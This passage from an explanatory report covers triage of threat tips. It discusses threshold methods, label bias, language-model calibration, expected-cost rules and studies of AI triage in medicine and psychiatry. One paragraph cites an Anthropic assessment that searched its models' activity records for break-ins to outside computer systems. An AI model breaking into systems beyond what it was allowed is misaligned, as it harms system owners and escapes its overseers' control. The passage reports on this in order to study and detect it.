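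The method first tests whether any harmless cases lie significantly beyond all the real threats on a given measure. If none do, it clears nobody on that measure. To set the margin, it takes the most extreme known threats, roughly the square root of the total, and calculates their average distance beyond the next most extreme one. With 50 known threats, the margin would therefore depend on about seven of them. The method then multiplies that distance by a factor that depends on how cautious the user wants to be, which is about 3 at the 95% setting. If the data suggest that scores have a fixed end point, it estimates that end point instead.

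The method makes stronger assumptions than conformal risk control. Real cases must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and very extreme scores must become rare quickly and in a particular mathematical form. Gruffaz and colleagues acknowledge that users may be unable to verify these assumptions, and call their analysis "an optimistic scenario". The guarantee is about what happens as the number of known cases grows, so it provides no firm figure for a center with only 50 known cases.

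They compared the method with about 18 others on four main datasets: credit card fraud, corruption among Brazilian public employees, cervical screening in Caracas, and an unnamed cancer-screening trial with 117 patients. They repeatedly trained on four-fifths of each dataset and tested on the rest. The table gives averages per test for the two large datasets, where "cleared" means harmless cases that the method correctly set aside.

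| Dataset and method | Real cases missed | Harmless cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| **Corruption** (about 86 real cases per test) | | |
| Extreme value method, 95% setting, with a logistic score | 0.1 | 957 (1.6%) |
| Neyman–Pearson with logistic regression | 0.5 | 783 (1.3%) |
| Threshold at the most extreme known cases | 1.6 | 1,744 (2.9%) |
| Balanced random forest | 26.3 | 41,567 (69%) |
| **Credit card fraud** (about 98 real cases per test) | | |
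| Extreme value method, 10% setting, on a logistic score | 0.2 | 4,919 (8.7%) |
| Neyman–Pearson with logistic regression | 0.7 | 12,196 (21%) |
| Ensemble that takes the most cautious of three models | 1.7 | 33,095 (58%) |
| Balanced random forest | 9.5 | 55,529 (98%) |

On the corruption data, the new method missed about one real case in every ten tests and beat the other strict methods. On the fraud data, its lead over them was narrower, and a setting the authors don't consider strict did best. On the cervical data, the simple threshold at the most extreme known cases beat the new method.

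At such low miss rates, examiners would still have to read almost every report, as the last column of the table shows. A tip center that could safely clear only 1.6% of its harmless reports would have to read about 1,476,000 of the 1,500,000. Even at 8.7%, it would have to read about 1,370,000. A method this strict could spare examiners the most obviously irrelevant tips, but it could not replace the examiners.

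### When future attackers differ from past ones

All these guarantees depend on future threats resembling the known ones. Suppose a screen misses 2% of the known kinds of threat but half of a new kind, such as threats written in the slang of a new online community. If the new kind makes up a tenth of next year's threats, the overall miss rate is 6.8%, more than three times the promised 2%. The center would not see this in its figures until somebody identified the missed threats.

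The corruption data contain a rule that could fail this way. None of the known corrupt officials had held more than ten distinct positions, so the method could clear anyone who had. It would then miss a corrupt official who had held eleven, and an official who learned the rule might take on more positions to avoid detection.

The known threats are also an unrepresentative sample. People often recognized them because an earlier screen ranked them high or an examiner found them alarming, and the threats that nobody recognized probably scored lower. A threshold based only on known threats will therefore tend to be too high, and it will miss a larger share of real threats than calculated.

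### When the labels record past decisions

Reviewers' past decisions, such as those the FBI used to train its tip score, are called proxy labels because they stand in for what the center wants to know. A model trained on them reproduces the reviewers' habits, and the usual tests do not reveal that it has done so.

Suppose that 60 of 100 real threats are explicit and 40 are veiled, and that examiners escalated 90% of the explicit ones but only 30% of the veiled ones, for a total of 54 + 12 = 66. A model that learns to predict "was escalated" perfectly will flag those 66 and miss the other 34. Tested against the same labels, it would appear to have a sensitivity of 100% and perfect calibration, but its true sensitivity is 66%. More data labeled the same way cannot expose the error, because the test labels contain it too.

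Using confirmed outcomes instead of decisions creates a different difficulty. The center has true labels mainly for reports that somebody investigated, and these are not a random sample, because examiners chose which reports to pursue. This is called the selective labels problem. If developers count every closed report as harmless, they train the model to treat past misses as harmless. If they leave closed reports out, the model learns only about the kinds of report that examiners already found suspicious.

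King and Zeng described a similar problem. A researcher compares liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who do not have the disease. Besides having cancer, the patients sought care, found the right specialist and had the right tests, so a model could treat signs of seeking care as signs of cancer. Similarly, a model that compares investigated threats with tips in general may learn what gets a tip investigated, such as a caller leaving a phone number.

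One solution is to choose the comparison group from people who had the same test and turned out to be healthy. For a tip center, that means comparing confirmed threats with reports that examiners investigated and found harmless. The result is valid only for the kinds of reports that get investigated, which leaves out the ones a screen might wrongly close. To learn about those, a center has to investigate a random sample of closed reports.

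The problem grows once the model's rankings determine which reports are investigated. Threats it ranks low go uninvestigated, so they are either labeled harmless in the next year's training data or left out of it. The next model is then even less likely to catch similar threats.

Wrong labels also cause problems for methods that depend on extreme cases, because a single harmless report recorded as a real threat can lower the threshold for all reports. Gruffaz and colleagues tried ignoring the few most extreme cases to reduce this sensitivity, but that increased misses when the labels were correct, so they went back to the original rule.

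### How well language models estimate probabilities

A center with too few known cases to train a model can instead ask a language model how likely a report is to be a real threat. Recent studies mostly agree that the answers work better as rankings than as probabilities. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested models on many prediction tasks without training them on examples, and found that they often misjudged the absolute level of risk even when they ranked cases well.

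*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026) shows the same pattern with a less common outcome. A frontier model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time. Still, its estimates ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71. It resolved about 5% of the conjectures it rated between 50% and 59%, and three of the eight it rated between 80% and 89%.

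*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three models forecasting real-world events systematically overestimated the chance of a yes answer. The same tendency in threat triage would produce false alarms.

Good calibration on one task does not guarantee it on another. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, had calibration errors of 0.033 and 0.022 on multiple-choice questions about scientific mechanisms. But every model tested had an error between 0.16 and 0.31 when judging whether an advance was feasible.

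Training can improve a model's calibration. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model on about 2,100 forecasting questions and cut its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than any frontier model in the comparison. That improvement is useful for questions with odds closer to even, but an average error of 13 percentage points would be too large to distinguish a 0.3% risk from a 3% one.

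Many models also give scores that are too coarse for rare events. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that models mostly stated their confidence in multiples of five, and mostly between 80% and 100%. A model that answers in steps of five percentage points cannot express a risk of 1 in 1,000. Its lowest answer above zero is 5%, which is 1,500 times the base rate in the running example. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found that stated confidence ranked cases well but gave operators only a handful of thresholds. Combining answers to repeated queries gave finer scores at ten times the cost. However, about two-thirds of the cases in that paper's tests were positive.

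Querying a model repeatedly is a poor way to measure very small risks. *TRIAGE* (2026), a study of risk prediction from hospital records, estimated probabilities by counting how often a model answered yes. This beat asking the model to state a probability once only at around 30 answers per question. Rarer events need far more answers. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) considered two patients with risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and a model that simulates 100 futures for each. The higher-risk patient gets the higher score only 9.4% of the time, because the event usually appears in none of either patient's simulations.

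Telling the model the base rate did not clearly help in the one direct test. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) tested how well language models picked out relevant studies for five literature reviews, with and without information about how many were relevant. The information had little influence and did not demonstrably improve the results. Giving the model several studies at once changed its decisions more, and the effect varied with how common relevant studies were. A threat report's score might therefore depend on which other reports the model reads alongside it.

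Newer models follow the rules of probability more consistently. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Imannezhad et al., 2026) reports violations in 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments, against 58.5% of people's. But a model can be consistent and still wrong about the level of risk. If it gives a threat a 40% chance of being real and a 60% chance of being harmless, the probabilities correctly sum to 100%, even if the true chance that the threat is real is 0.1%.

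None of these studies tested language models on events nearly as rare as real threats, so there is no direct evidence that a model can tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 30,000 risk. A center can recalibrate a language model's answers against its own outcomes, as it would any other score, but it then needs the same 100 or so real cases in each band. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) found that even checking whether a model's confidence tracks its errors takes between 35 and 139 errors. Two of the models it tested were confident in 96% of their wrong answers, but they made too few errors to determine whether their confidence tracked them.

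## How to set the threshold when a miss costs far more than a false alarm

To decide what to do with a report, a tip center needs to know the downsides of acting and how much harm acting might prevent, as well as the probability that the threat is real. This is true even if the probability is perfectly calibrated.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a report has a probability p of concerning a real threat. An attack would cause a loss L. Acting on the report, for example by sending the police to talk to the person, would cost c and have a probability e of preventing the attack.

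If the center does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. If it acts, it pays c, and the expected loss from an attack falls to p × (1 − e) × L. Acting is therefore the better choice when

p × e × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (e × L)

The right-hand side of the second version is the threshold. It is lower when the action has few downsides or is effective, or when the attack would be very harmful.

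Computer scientists call this cost-sensitive classification. The standard reference is Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, who starts from four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth. The threshold is the probability at which acting and not acting have the same expected cost:

threshold = (false alarm − correct set-aside) / (false alarm − correct set-aside + miss − hit)

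Each term in the formula is the cost of that outcome. In threat triage, a false alarm costs c, a correct set-aside costs nothing, and a miss costs L. A hit costs c + (1 − e) × L, because the center pays for the visit and still suffers the attack if the visit fails. The formula then reduces to c / (e × L).

A common shortcut assigns no cost to correct decisions, so the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a study of cybersecurity alerts, assumes that a missed attack costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. If a tip center used this shortcut with the full loss L as the cost of a miss, it would be assuming that a visit always prevents the attack. If visits work only half the time, its threshold would be half what it should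 be.

Elkan pointed out that it can be rational to act as if something improbable were true. A bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because the loss from fraud would be much greater than the annoyance to an honest customer. That loss grows with the size of the payment. Similarly, missing a real threat against a full stadium would cause a larger loss, L, than missing one against a single house, so a probability that justifies a visit for the stadium threat may not justify one for the house threat.

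### A separate threshold for each action

Suppose an attack would cause a loss of $100 million and acting in time prevents half of all attacks. The table gives the threshold for each of four actions. All the costs are invented, and $50 is a high estimate for ten minutes of an examiner's time.

| Action | Cost | Threshold | Compared with the average report's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report | $50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 times |
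| Phone the tipster | $200 | 1 in 250,000 | 0.12 times |
| Send police to visit | $20,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 12 times |
| Watch the person for weeks | $500,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 times |

The base rate in the running example, 1 in 30,000, lies between the thresholds for a phone call and a visit. So every report is worth reading, but police should visit only when the risk is at least 12 times the average. A single threshold for "dangerous" would be wrong for most of these actions. If the center read only reports with a risk of at least 1 in 2,500, the threshold for a visit, it would skip reports that are well worth $50 of an examiner's time.

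The threshold for reading is too low if reading leads to many needless visits. The examiners in the running example wrongly pass on 5% of harmless reports. If police visited everyone the examiners passed on, each harmless report would cost an average of $1,000 in visits, plus the $50 to read it. The examiners also miss 10% of the real threats they read. With both errors included, reading a report is worth the cost only if the chance that it is a real threat is above about 1 in 43,000.

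The average report is still worth reading, but the reports that the software set aside are not, since only about 1 in 594,000 of them is a real threat. Whether software may safely close reports unread depends partly on what examiners do after reading them. If examiners phoned the tipster before asking for a visit, their 5% error rate would add about $10 per harmless report instead of $1,000, plus the cost of any visits that still followed. Reports that are much less likely to be real threats would then be worth reading.

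The threshold depends as much on how well the action works as on its cost. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. The estimate that police visits prevent 50% of attacks is a guess. If they prevent only 5%, the threshold for a visit rises from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 250.

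### When staff can handle only so many cases

The rule assumes that the center can act whenever action is worth the cost. In the running example, about 1 in 317 of the reports that the software flags is a real threat, so the average flagged report merits a visit under the rule. That would mean 15,000 visits a year and cost $300 million. If the police can make only 1,000 visits, they should make the 1,000 most valuable ones.

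The threshold is now the risk of the last person visited. If that was 1 in 200, the next visit would have been worth nearly $250,000 in prevented harm and cost $20,000. Managers can see from this difference how much they would gain from another officer. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) makes a similar comparison for social programs, between greater screening capacity and a better model, and concludes that prediction isn't always the most important part of the system.

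A fixed daily quota also makes the threshold change with the workload. On a quiet day the police would visit people who pose little risk, and on a busy day they would pass over people who pose much more. Extra capacity can reduce this problem, though at a higher price. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, studied a hypothetical model for admitting patients to intensive care when only three beds are free. Letting the hospital convert surgical beds for very high-risk patients recovered some of the lost benefit but made each false alarm more costly. A police force could borrow detectives from other work in the same way. If a visit by a borrowed detective costs $60,000, the threshold for that visit is about 1 in 833.

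When capacity is short, the center should rank reports by the harm that acting would prevent, p × e × L, instead of by p alone. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ferzana, 2026) simulated 500 emergency patients competing for 50 scans and 30 monitored beds. Allocating places by expected benefit produced 18–25% more benefit than treating patients above a fixed risk threshold until places ran out, though both policies used equally accurate predictions. The advantage grew as places became scarcer. The size of the gain means little for a tip center, because the simulation scored both policies on expected benefit, which the first policy was designed to maximize.

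A quota limits how many reports people review, but not how many real threats they miss. *CT0* (2026), a study of an AI model for cybersecurity, tested a quota on about 1.59 million alerts grouped into 47,064 records. With room to review a quarter of the records each hour, the model's ranking kept only 6.0% of those linked to an attack. Sorting by the number of alerts in each record kept 42.4%, and a random choice would have kept about 25%. The workload was the same for all three methods, so a manager who looked only at workload would not have seen the difference. The model received only the type of alert and a rough count, so the result doesn't show how it would rank fuller reports.

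*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) therefore reports the miss rate alongside the share of alerts that reach an analyst.

### Capping the miss rate

A center that doesn't want to put a price on an attack can instead decide the largest share of real threats it is willing to miss. It then picks the screen with the fewest false alarms among those that stay within that limit. This is called a Neyman–Pearson rule, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, the statisticians who developed the idea.

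The best screen for a required sensitivity ranks reports by how many times more common their features are among real threats than among harmless reports, then flags them from the top down until it reaches that sensitivity. Ranking reports by a well-calibrated probability of being a real threat gives the same order, so this rule differs from the expected-cost rule only in its threshold.

A cap on misses still implies how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional threat caught. In the study of multiple sclerosis patients described earlier, raising the sensitivity from 63% to 90% meant flagging 2,426 more patients to find 14 more cases. A hospital that insists on 90% is therefore accepting about 172 needless follow-ups for each additional case, whether or not anyone has calculated that number.

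*REFINE* (2026), a system for triaging companies' security alerts, sets the strictest possible cap on misses. It rejects any strategy that misses an attack in its test data, then ranks the rest by how many harmless alerts they correctly dismiss. As noted earlier, though, a screen that misses none of 50 known threats could still have a true miss rate of 5.8%.

### Rules that weigh the worst outcomes

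The expected-cost rule treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 million as equal to a certain loss of $100,000. Someone who fears catastrophe more than that might prefer to minimize the average loss in the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth, which is called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) combines conditional value at risk (CVaR) with credal sets, which are ranges of plausible probabilities for each case. The range widens when the training data contain few similar cases. The model then chooses the action that does best under the least favorable probability in the range.

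They tested the method on simulated patients who were healthy, had flu or had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each action had a cost that depended on the patient's true condition:

| True condition | Send home | Treat for flu | Admit to intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Flu | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 20 | 14 | 2 |

Suppose a patient is either healthy or septic, and the model's best estimate of the chance of sepsis is 5%. Sending the patient home then has an expected cost of 1, against 7.7 for intensive care. But if the model has seen few similar patients and the chance could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, sending the patient home could have an expected cost as high as 10, while intensive care could never exceed 8. A cautious rule would admit the patient. (This leaves out the CVaR part of the method.)

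The researchers made the task hard by giving some septic patients nearly healthy readings and others an unusual presentation, with only about six of the unusual cases in the training data. An ordinary model that minimized expected cost had a conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst outcomes, of 10.2. The new method cut this by about a third, to 6.7, but raised the average cost over all patients by about a fifth, from 1.63 to 1.97.

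The advantage shrank as the training data included more of the unusual cases. With 30 of them, the ordinary model's CVaR was 7.4 and the new method's was 6.49. A tip center usually has few examples of any particular kind of threat, so it is closer to the situation where the method helped most. However, about a fifth of the simulated patients had sepsis, and the largest loss from a mistake was only two and a half times the largest loss from a precaution.

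On a tip line, looking only at the worst tenth of outcomes would change little by itself. If police visit fewer than a tenth of the people reported, every visit and every missed attack falls within the worst tenth, so minimizing the average of that tenth is the same as minimizing the overall average. The credal set could be more useful, because it would raise the priority of reports unlike any the model has seen, such as a threat in unfamiliar slang.

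### What a heavier penalty for misses gains and costs

Developers can also build the relative harm of misses and false alarms into training. In *CRS-Triage*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to assign emergency patients to five levels of urgency. They varied how heavily the training penalized under-triage (rating a patient as less urgent than the correct level) compared with over-triage (the opposite mistake). The main dataset covered 418,100 emergency visits, a fifth of which the researchers set aside for testing.

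| Penalty for under-triage, relative to over-triage | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% |

Tripling the penalty for under-triage relative to over-triage cut under-triage by 3.4 percentage points and added 2.5 points of over-triage. Raising the ratio from three to five cut under-triage by another 1.6 points but added 3.4 points of over-triage, about three times as much for each point avoided as before. The pattern was similar in a second dataset. Qiang and colleagues considered a ratio of three a practical compromise.

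Under-triage was still 8% at the highest penalty. A penalty makes the model more likely to rate ambiguous patients as urgent, but it doesn't supply the information needed to tell them apart. Letting the model defer cases reduced under-triage further. When it referred the least certain fifth of cases for further assessment, under-triage among the rest was 4.7%, compared with 9.6% when it rated everyone.

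Penalties of this kind can also reduce misses in medical imaging. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) multiplied the training penalty by 20 when a model called a malignant image benign, and by 5 when it called a benign image malignant. This cut the share of malignancies missed by 20% to 92% on four datasets, compared with a common training method.

For the models of 2001, Elkan instead recommended training on the data as they are and then applying the threshold to the model's probabilities. A tip center that does this can calculate a new threshold without retraining the model if the cost of a visit changes or the center adds a new kind of response. The four baselines in the imaging study were other training methods, so the results don't show whether lowering an ordinary model's threshold would have worked as well.

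### Whether a large enough loss justifies acting on everything

If an attack is terrible enough, the expected-cost rule seems to justify acting on every report, however unlikely the threat. In the running example, the threshold for a visit falls to the average report's risk when L reaches $1.2 billion. Police would then visit all 1.5 million people reported each year, about 4,100 a day, at a cost of $30 billion.

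This leaves out what the center already knows about each report. Only about 1 in 594,000 of the reports that the software sets aside as least worrying is real. Visiting the people in those reports as well would be worth the expense only if an attack caused a loss of about $24 billion or more. Elkan's analysis also shows that acting on every report is right, whatever the probabilities, when a false alarm costs no more than leaving a harmless person alone. That is nearly true of running a report through software, but not of sending police to someone's door.

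A limited budget further weakens the objection. If police can make 1,000 visits, doubling the loss L for every report doubles the value of every visit but leaves the same 1,000 reports at the top of the list. A larger loss is a reason to hire more officers, but the center still has to choose whom they visit first.

Visits can also harm innocent people, and that harm still counts however large L is. Suppose that 1 visit in 100,000 leads to an innocent person's death, that an attack would kill ten people, and that a visit prevents half of attacks. Visits then save more lives than they take only when the risk of an attack is above 1 in 500,000. Visiting everyone whose report the software had set aside would kill about 15 people a year and save about 12. Placing a higher value on life wouldn't change this result, because it would increase the harm and the benefit by the same proportion.

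With these invented numbers, counting only deaths would not rule out visiting the person in an average report, where the risk is 1 in 30,000. The reasons against visiting are the other harms, such as fear, humiliation and lost jobs, and the legal limits on the police, which apply however large L is.

Finally, extra alarms can increase misses by making examiners less accurate. Suppose the center loosens the software's threshold so that it catches 99% of threats instead of 95%, while its specificity falls from 99% to 90%. Examiners would receive about 150,000 flags a year instead of 15,000. If they still recognized 90% of the real threats among those flags, the software and examiners together would catch 89% of threats instead of 85.5%. But if the extra work reduced the share they recognized to 80%, the combined figure would be only 79%.

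The break-even point is about 86%, so a drop of four percentage points in reviewers' performance would cancel the entire gain. If it falls further, a larger L makes the looser threshold worse, because the additional misses do more harm. A later section covers experiments on how much reviewers' performance falls.

In the sepsis experiment, two variants of the cautious rule, which lacked the new method's way of estimating uncertainty, sent nearly every patient to intensive care. They too reduced the worst outcomes, but their average cost was roughly three times the ordinary model's.

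### Who should choose the cost ratio

In medicine, Vickers and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the doctor, often after discussion with the patient. A doctor who would do ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Some patients worry more about cancer and others about the biopsy, so reasonable thresholds differ.

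A tip center can't leave the choice of threshold to whoever bears the harm, because a miss hurts the victims of an attack, a false alarm hurts the person reported, and neither takes part in the decision. Engineers shouldn't make the choice by default either, as they do whenever they keep a standard setting. Elkan noted that ordinary learning methods implicitly use a threshold of 50%, which treats the two errors as equally bad.

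Officials who answer to the public for both misses and false alarms should choose the threshold and put their choice in writing. An AI company makes the same choice privately when it decides which users to report to the police, as OpenAI did when it changed its referral standard.

Decision curves let those officials see what their choice would do before they commit to it. A decision curve plots the net benefit of each option at a range of thresholds. Net benefit is the number of hits minus a penalty for false alarms, and the threshold determines the penalty:

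net benefit = hits − false alarms × threshold / (1 − threshold)

At a threshold of 1 in 2,500, for example, 2,499 needless visits offset one hit. Vickers and colleagues divide net benefit by the number of patients, but yearly totals are easier to read when threats are rare. The table shows the net benefit of four policies in the running example.

| Who gets a police visit | Threshold 1 in 250 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 25,000 |
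|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone reported | −5,974 | −550 | −10 |
| Everyone the software flags | −13 | 41.5 | 46.9 |
| Those the examiners also pass on | 39.7 | 42.4 | 42.7 |

At all three thresholds, visiting everyone is worse than visiting nobody. The examiners' check is essential at 1 in 250, but at 1 in 2,500 it barely improves on the software alone. At 1 in 25,000 the check does harm, because the five or so threats a year that the examiners wrongly close outweigh the 14,000 needless visits they prevent. The net benefit here excludes the cost of the examiners' time, which is small compared with the cost of the visits.

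Officials therefore don't need to agree on an exact ratio. If they agree that a missed threat is between 250 and 2,500 times as bad as a needless visit, the same policy is best across the whole range. If some of them think the ratio could be 25,000, the table shows that their disagreement affects the decision, so they have to resolve it.

Published decision curves usually cover higher thresholds. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* bases its conclusions on thresholds from 5% to 30%. A missed cancer counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral at 5%, and about 2.3 times as much at 30%. On such a chart, every threshold in the table above would be squeezed against the left edge, so a tip center would need a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the threshold by ten.

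## What language models catch and miss when they screen reports

A language model can screen reports without training on past cases. Staff write the criteria, and software sends them to the model along with the report and any earlier reports about the same person. The model returns a category, its reasons, and usually a score or confidence rating. For the tip about the former classmate, the criteria might define four levels of urgency and list what counts toward each, such as a named target, a date, or access to a weapon. The software then puts the tip in the queue for its category, and an examiner sees the model's reasons beside the text.

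Two older methods can screen reports with less computing power. A keyword rule flags any report that contains a listed word, and a trained classifier learns from labeled examples which words go with which label. Suppose the classmate wrote that nobody at the school would ever forget graduation day. A keyword rule would probably miss this but flag a joke about killing a brother for eating someone's leftovers. A classifier can tell the two apart only if its training data contained similar sentences. A language model can often recognize both the veiled threat and the joke because it has learned from so much ordinary text.

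Preparing text for a classifier can also remove context. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) notes that traditional methods often strip out punctuation, hashtags, numbers and web addresses at this stage, which can make their results less consistent on new data. A number removed from a threat might be a date or a room number.

Running a language model on everything is expensive, so older methods remain useful: a simpler scan can pick out what the model should review. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took this approach when it searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for break-ins to outside computer systems. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million records (1.9%) that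 the scan flagged. An earlier, narrower search had missed a set of records, one of which contained a fourth break-in.

Keyword rules are the most consistent of the three methods because the same text always gets the same result. A language model can change its rating when someone rewords the report, adds an irrelevant fact or asks for the answer in a different format.

### The ChatGPT Health test

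The best-known recent test of AI triage comes from medicine. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that gives health guidance, including how soon to see a doctor. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on invented patients in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Nature Medicine, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results. Three physicians set the correct urgency on a four-level scale, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

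The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as lack of insurance, and whether the patient mentioned someone else's opinion of how serious the problem was. That gave 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, and 960 answers in total.

ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 33 of its 64 answers about clear emergencies (52%), each time advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. But the 64 answers came from only four cases, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, the service made no such errors in 128 answers. It also overestimated the urgency in 65% of its answers about non-urgent cases.

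In the asthma case, the model's explanation mentioned a warning sign in the patient's blood but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A model screening tips could similarly mention that the classmate had bought a rifle but discount the purchase because he hunts.

In borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two levels, the rating shifted in 13.3% of answers that mentioned another person's opinion and 3.3% of those that did not. This is good evidence that such opinions affect borderline ratings. They had no significant effect in clear cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues emphasize that most shifts were toward less urgent care, but only 21 of 40 were, which is weak evidence that such opinions mostly lower ratings. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, though the test was too small to rule out a sizable one.

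A more worrying result for threat screening involved a 27-year-old who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the message contained only his symptoms and history, a banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers. When it also included normal lab results, which had no bearing on his risk of suicide, the banner appeared in none. A tip center might see the same effect if it added a clean criminal record to a report about a threat.

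### Why a second test got different results

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reran the original cases on six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself. They kept the medical facts the same but changed the wording and the answer format. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergency cases.

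| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter from A to D, with an explanation and confidence score | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Much of the difference arose when two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, converted all the free-text answers into ratings. A typical answer told the patient to get care the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar test came back high. The two models rated this as less than an emergency. A physician on the team reviewed two sampled answers of this kind and considered that rating appropriate. The physician also disagreed with the original study that the asthma case belonged in the top category.

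Free text did not always produce the lower rating. On an asthma case the team wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but never chose the matching letter in 25 multiple-choice tries. Two Claude models got it right every time in both formats. A center therefore has to test a model with the exact instructions and answer format it plans to use, and retest it whenever either changes.

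About 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient. Single-letter answers leave this out. A tip center could keep this information by adding a category for reports that need a follow-up call. Without that category, the model has to classify a report even when it lacks a fact that an examiner could get by asking the tipster, such as whether the classmate owns a gun.

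### Messages about suicide and violence

Psychiatric emergencies are closer to threat reports, because the evidence is mostly what people say and do. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models from eight companies on 112 invented cases. The cases covered 28 kinds of situation, each at four levels of urgency, and a few of the situations involved a risk of homicide. Each model received definitions of the four levels and had to choose one, give reasons, summarize the risk, suggest a next step and rate its confidence. A British public research fund paid for the study, though two of the study's authors work for Microsoft, which makes a competing chatbot.

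| Correct level | Rated correctly | Rated too urgent | Rated not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46% | 54% | – |
| Within a week | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Within 24 to 48 hours | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Emergency | 94% | – | 6% |

The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies. Many of these answers described the person as getting much worse but gave a lower rating because a standard sign, such as current violence or active suicidal intent, was absent. The models reported "high" confidence in all 23 answers and in about 96% of answers overall, so a center could not use the confidence rating to choose which reports to recheck.

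The models ranked the cases similarly and differed mainly in their thresholds between levels. Adjusting the thresholds for each model improved accuracy without losing any emergencies, even on messages that another model had written about the same cases. A center could do the same if it has enough cases with known outcomes. Random variation was a minor problem, since repeated queries with the same message nearly always gave the same rating.

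Real tips would probably be harder to rate. A typical message in the study was 564 words long and contained every fact needed for the correct rating, whereas a tip center may have only a few sentences from someone who knows little.

The study was also too small to measure false alarms at the level a tip line needs. It had about 420 trials with routine cases. Even if the models had never rated one of them an emergency, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.7%, at 95% confidence. At the running example's 1,500,000 reports a year, that would mean about 11,000 false alarms. The real uncertainty is greater, because the 420 trials reused the same 28 cases.

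Direct research on violent threats is scarcer. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* found only a few earlier studies of such language in English, and used open models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama-2 families, which are now old. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) notes that people often disagree about whether an online post is violent. The answer may depend on a feud or friendship that the post does not mention.

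Language models, or at least older ones, also struggle with indirect wording. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave eight widely used models 1,308 test cases that implied suicidal thoughts, and found that the models had difficulty detecting them. The psychiatric cases above state the relevant facts outright, which may partly explain why models did so much better on them.

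### Security reports and newer models

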